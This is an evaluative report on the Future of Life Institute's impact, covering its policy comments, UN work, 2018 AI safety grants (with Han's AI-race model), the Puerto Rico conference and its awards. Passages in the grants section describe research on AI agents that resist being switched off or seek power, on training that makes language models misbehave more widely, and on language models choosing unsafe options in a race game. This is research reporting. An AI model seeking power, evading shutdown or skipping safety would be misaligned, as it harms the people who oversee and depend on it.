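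In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact claims as far as the law allows, and HUD has since moved to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would not end these claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring them under the Fair Housing Act itself. But it would leave the courts to decide how far a landlord may rely on an algorithm, the question FLI wanted HUD to handle with more care.

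### The UN panel

The UN secretary-general's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, published its report in June 2019. The panel recommended that people be able to get explanations of AI systems' decisions, that humans remain accountable for those decisions, and that nobody delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The UN then invited FLI to help refine and carry out this recommendation as a co-leader with the governments of France and Finland and the UN agency Global Pulse. When Brown said in December 2019 that he looked forward to this, it was still only an invitation.

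The work of this group and several others contributed to the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Secretary-General António Guterres published in June 2020. In it he announced plans for an advisory body on AI. He created the body in October 2023, and the UN traced the idea to the roadmap. In 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025.

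The 2020 roadmap therefore has a documented connection to the UN's present AI bodies, but FLI's part in it is less certain. FLI helped to run one of the consultations behind an early step, but there is no evidence in this sequence that it suggested the advisory body, which could equally have come from France, Finland or Guterres's own staff. Guterres also acted only three years after the roadmap, when the release of ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for governments, and by then he would have had good reason to appoint advisers without any roadmap.

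### Influence that leaves no trace

Comparing drafts can show that FLI had access to officials, what it asked them for, and whether the final wording moved in that direction. It can also disprove a claim of influence if the wording was there before FLI commented. It can't show that officials made a change because of FLI, since they may have already planned it or heard the same request from a more powerful group.

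The method also misses some real influence. If a conversation persuades an official to leave a bad idea out of the first draft, there is no later change to find. Brown said his favourite work of 2019 was of this kind, off-the-record talks with policymakers in what he called "an old-fashioned, face-to-face type business". This approach makes sense because an official can admit doubts in private that she could never express in a public reply, and a small institute is more likely to get her attention in a meeting than with one comment among 45,000. Brown also looked for many minor improvements that would add up over time, most of them too small to announce.

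He credited the Asilomar principles and FLI's research grants with getting him access. If he was right, the principles may have helped FLI gain access more than they influenced California law.

Tegmark advised AI researchers to work out detailed policy proposals even if leaders ignored them. He argued that something would eventually go wrong, and leaders would then want a plan that experts had already agreed on. On that view, a 2019 meeting with no visible result might still be useful many years later.

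FLI could give the same account if its private meetings had achieved nothing, because staff want to believe in their work and officials are often polite to people who offer advice. FLI could have reduced this problem without giving up confidentiality by writing down its requests before each meeting, then letting a donor or an outside evaluator compare them with the final text and talk to the officials in private. For the NIST plan, Brown would only have had to name the passage.

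## Grants, the Puerto Rico conference and the awards: the scholarly record

Researchers normally name their funders at the end of a paper, so a grant is easier to trace than a private talk with an official. These acknowledgments show who paid for the work, but not whether someone else would have funded it.

### The ten grants

In the 2018 round, 181 teams asked the Future of Life Institute for $47 million. It funded ten of them, or 5.5%, with 4.3% of the money requested. The average applicant wanted about $260,000 and the average winner got $200,000. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, named the recipients and the sums:

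| Recipient | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yale | Governance of advanced AI | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | Controlling a mathematically ideal general AI | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | Learning the preferences of different kinds of people | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | Splitting hard reasoning into small tasks | $225,000 |
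| The Anh Han | Teesside | Incentives for safety in an AI race | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Cambridge | Measures of generality and the risks of different kinds of AGI | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone | Texas | Teaching robots morality through human feedback | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | MIT | How people cooperate with unfamiliar partners | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Inferring goals from the behaviour of several agents | $100,000 |
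| James Miller | Smith College | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

The low success rate shows that many more researchers wanted money for this work than FLI could support. It is not evidence of how good or bad the 171 rejected proposals were.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told applicants in its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, that strong proposals would state what they aimed to produce, such as papers or software, and when. FLI could therefore have published a comparison of planned and actual results. Its *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page marks the round as completed but has only the ten original abstracts and no list of papers. FLI did better with its first round, from 2015. Conn linked to a full list of that round's publications, and FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna counted more than 40 papers.

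### Han's model of an AI race

The clearest result of the 2018 grants is *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models developers racing to build a dominant AI system. In every round, each developer either follows safety procedures or skips them. Skipping them saves money and makes the developer faster by a factor *s*. But a developer that always skips them has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and one that skips them half the time runs half that risk. In each round, someone may also detect the unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing for that round. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

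In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones would, but they finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. On average, they earn *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per round as the safe pair, so developers as a group do better by being safe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour may still fail to spread. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts again multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). If both kinds of rival are equally likely, a safe developer does better on average only when 1/2 > 3/2 × *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

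If skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk is enough to make developers take precautions. Below 33%, they earn more if they all skip them. In between, they would all gain from safety, but competition pushes them to skip it, so regulation helps. This middle range grows as more developers join, because a single developer who skips safety can win the race. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, Han and colleagues found that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

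These conclusions depend heavily on what counts as welfare. Han and colleagues used the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race, though they also tried disasters that hurt several competitors at once. By that measure, with the 50% speed advantage, a 30% chance of disaster is low enough to leave developers alone, which few members of the public would accept if the disaster could reach them. A regulator would also need to know the risk, the speed advantage and the length of the race, and nobody can measure any of these well. The model is more useful for showing why voluntary safety can fail than for deciding when to regulate.

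The paper appeared in July 2019, a year after the award, but FLI's staff reported no result in their review of 2019. Three of its four authors credited the FLI grant, and two of them also had Portuguese or European funding. The fourth named only Portuguese grants. The paper covers only the first part of Han's proposal. Han had also planned to compare rewards with punishments, and pressure from peers with pressure from institutions.

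Han has since tested the race on people. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one but raised the chance of losing everything if that player won. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

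The model's 78% threshold lies between the two higher risks, so people who behaved like the developers in the model would have played much more safely at 90% than at 60%. Domingos and Han had planned this comparison and found no clear difference. The prize in their game was smaller than the 2019 formula assumes, so the threshold applies only roughly, but their own evolutionary model of the new game also predicted a shift towards caution at 90%. Unsafe choices were associated with an opponent's unsafe move in the previous round, falling behind, and the player's own first move. These associations came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated. Players' taste for risk, measured before the game, barely predicted their choices.

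In August 2026 Han and others gave the same game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Are More Diverse* that GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's Gemini models 73–83%. People chose it a little more than half the time. These figures may be a poor guide to how the models would behave in a real race, because a model can repeat a game's rules without following its progress. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, it correctly answered 97% of the questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move would change the game's state. Telling a model to take more risks also raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the wording of the prompt can matter more than the game.

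Han credited a British research council for his part in the August study and did not mention FLI. FLI therefore paid for the start of this work but not for its latest step. Han had published on the evolution of cooperation since at least 2011, and when he won the FLI grant he called it a first opportunity to study safety in the AI race explicitly. He is still studying it eight years later. He had reason to be polite about his funder and might have found the money elsewhere, but the grant probably changed what he worked on.

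### Hutter, Dafoe, Evans and Hernández-Orallo

Hutter developed a theory called Universal AI. Its central agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it. AIXI is not part of the world it models, so it cannot properly consider that someone might switch it off or alter its program. In *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's page about his grant, Hutter said the main gap was the lack of a theory of agents embedded in the real world. He also wanted to address several agents at once, safe exploration, and goals that match human values.

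*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote during the grant period, closely fits this subject. It describes an agent that would eventually have no incentive to seek power in the outside world. But the paper credits Open Philanthropy and the Australian Research Council, so FLI can't count it as a product of its grant. No paper crediting FLI's grant to Hutter has been found, though one may exist.

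The gap remains open, and seven years after the award Hutter was still working out exactly what goes wrong. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to state AIXI's commonly alleged failures precisely and to prove that they occur. It concentrates on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations, instead of treating its actions as free choices made from outside. This is progress, since researchers had often asserted the failures without proof.

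Dafoe's grant supported a programme at Oxford, now called GovAI, that was already under way. He planned work on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify international agreements, and the properties of AI that matter most to states. GovAI listed a widely cited survey of AI researchers' forecasts, which Dafoe and Evans co-authored, among its publications for 2018. This paper should not be credited to FLI's grant, because the researchers had carried out the survey in 2016 and Dafoe's grant proposal appears to cite it as existing evidence. His programme also had much larger donors, so FLI's $276,000 probably made less difference there than a similar sum did for Han.

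Evans wanted to test a method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing these to AI assistants. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole process, and the person uses it to answer still harder questions. The method works only if people can split difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces. Evans proposed to test this with people in place of the AI assistants. He has since become known for other research, on whether language models give truthful answers and on how narrow training can make them misbehave more widely. This later work shows that FLI picked a strong researcher, but it is not a result of the project.

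Hernández-Orallo asked whether generality should be measured separately from capability. A system that is mediocre at a thousand tasks is more general than one that is superb at five, and the two may be dangerous in different ways. He had published a book on measuring intelligence in humans, animals and machines in 2017, so the FLI grant extended an existing interest.

### Who went to Puerto Rico

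Six of the ten grant winners attended the Puerto Rico conference, as did Han's co-author Luís Moniz Pereira. The event began with a technical workshop on 3 and 4 January 2019, and the main conference ran until 7 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI* (2019) has short biographies of about 135 participants, including Stuart Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman.

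Tegmark said that the Chinese turnout made the meeting feel less like a "little western club". Eight participants, about 6% of the total, worked for organisations in mainland China, and one more taught at a university in Hong Kong. Three of the eight came from Tencent's research institute. DeepMind alone had at least fourteen people there. Five of the eight appeared on panels or in debates, so the Chinese participants were more prominent than their share of the attendance. Tiejun Huang of Peking University discussed whether to build superintelligence, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences debated possible paths to AGI with Bengio and Bostrom. Tegmark was right that the group was more international than before, but it was still overwhelmingly Western.

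Gronlund (2019) published the full schedule in *Beneficial AGI 2019*. The organisers surveyed the participants and built panels around the questions they disagreed on most: whether to build superintelligence, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, whether AGI should be conscious, and what goal civilisation should strive for. Other sessions covered technical safety, cooperation between competing developers, and how people could find income and purpose if AGI took all their jobs. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, spoke at the workshop about training agents to follow human intentions, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke there about embedded agency, the gap Hutter had named.

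Little independent testimony exists about how useful any of this was. CSER (2019), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, wrote that it was "delighted to participate", but it copied most of its description almost word for word from FLI. The other accounts come from FLI's own staff and founders. Davey remembered the conference as "an amazing start to the year" and valued its focus on the long term when most AI conferences dealt with near-term effects.

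### What came out of the conference

On the last morning, participants voted electronically to rank a list of action items. Gronlund left both the list and the result off the conference page, though the ranking could have been the conference's main product. The page has no joint statement either. She posted slides and videos of many of the talks, with the speakers' permission. FLI also recorded a podcast in Puerto Rico with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley about machines that learn what people want by cooperating with them.

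Aguirre admitted that some of the conference's ideas were not being pursued, and added that finding "the people and the money and the time" was a very different task from having ideas. He didn't name the projects, so outsiders can't check how many survived.

The Augmented Intelligence Summit of March 2019 is the most obvious candidate for a result of the Puerto Rico conference. Aguirre helped to organise it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme includes two people who had attended the conference, Gaia Dempsey and Shahar Avin. Participants practised imagining a good future with AI in detail, which resembles the exercises at the conference. However, FLI published the list of speakers on 22 February, less than seven weeks after the conference ended, so planning had probably begun before the conference. Aguirre may also have invited Dempsey and Avin simply because he already knew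 them.

The 2017 Asilomar meeting produced 23 principles, which were vague, but people could sign them, legislators could endorse them and critics could quote them. The Puerto Rico conference produced nothing as visible. One reason may be its subject, since people who disagree about whether superintelligence should exist will struggle to agree on rules for it. Confidentiality may also have helped participants from rival companies and countries speak freely, but FLI could have published the ranked list without revealing who said what.

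Some participants went on to important jobs. Daniela Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic two years later. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. FLI had invited people who were already rising in a small field, so their careers can't be credited to the conference. Friendships formed over those five days may have mattered later, but no participant is known to have attributed a decision to them.

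### Petrov and the chain of command

The other two claims concern events long before FLI existed. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites when the system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. FLI wrote in its annual report that he "helped prevent an all-out US-Russian nuclear war".

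Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report it. He could not launch anything, and political and military leaders would have decided whether to retaliate. If he had called the attack real, his superiors could still have waited for ground-based radar, which within minutes would have shown no missiles. They might well have waited, since five missiles would have been a strange way to start a nuclear war. But relations with Washington were terrible that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and a confirmed warning would have left frightened leaders very little time.

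"Helped prevent" is therefore defensible if it means that Petrov removed one source of danger, but not if it means that war would have followed without him, which nobody can know. FLI also claimed that he chose to "ignore algorithms" and follow his gut. Petrov did speak of a gut feeling, but he also had reasons: the reported attack was too small, the satellite system was new, and radar had not confirmed it. He weighed the computer's warning against other evidence, which is a better lesson for people who work with AI than trusting instinct.

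FLI was less careful about the winner of its first award, Vasili Arkhipov, writing that he "single-handedly prevented a nuclear attack on the US" during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Arkhipov was a senior officer on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and by the best-known account he helped to calm a captain who wanted to fire it at American warships near Cuba. Firing it could have started a wider war. Much of the story depends on one shipmate's memories, published decades later, and other officers remembered the episode differently.

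### Meselson and the biological weapons ban

The evidence is better for the work of Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who received the 2019 award. Kumar called him "a driving force" behind the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He had argued against biological weapons inside and outside the US government since 1963. When President Nixon ordered a review of the American programme in 1969, Meselson sent papers to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November. Meselson then argued that the decision should also cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and Nixon extended it to them in February 1970.

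But Meselson was one of several forces. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also wanted to end the programme, and officials doubted that biological weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal. Nixon also faced public anger over chemical weapons after an accident near an army test site in Utah killed thousands of sheep. The convention itself grew out of Britain's 1968 proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone, made before Nixon took office. Kumar's phrase "a driving force" is consistent with all of this. Meselson probably made the American renunciation more complete, and that made the treaty easier to reach.

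Kumar's next claim, that the ban "has prevented one of the most inhumane forms of warfare", is much harder to defend. No country has fought a large biological war since 1972, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited using such weapons, and generals had reason to avoid weapons that could infect their own troops. The convention also has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.
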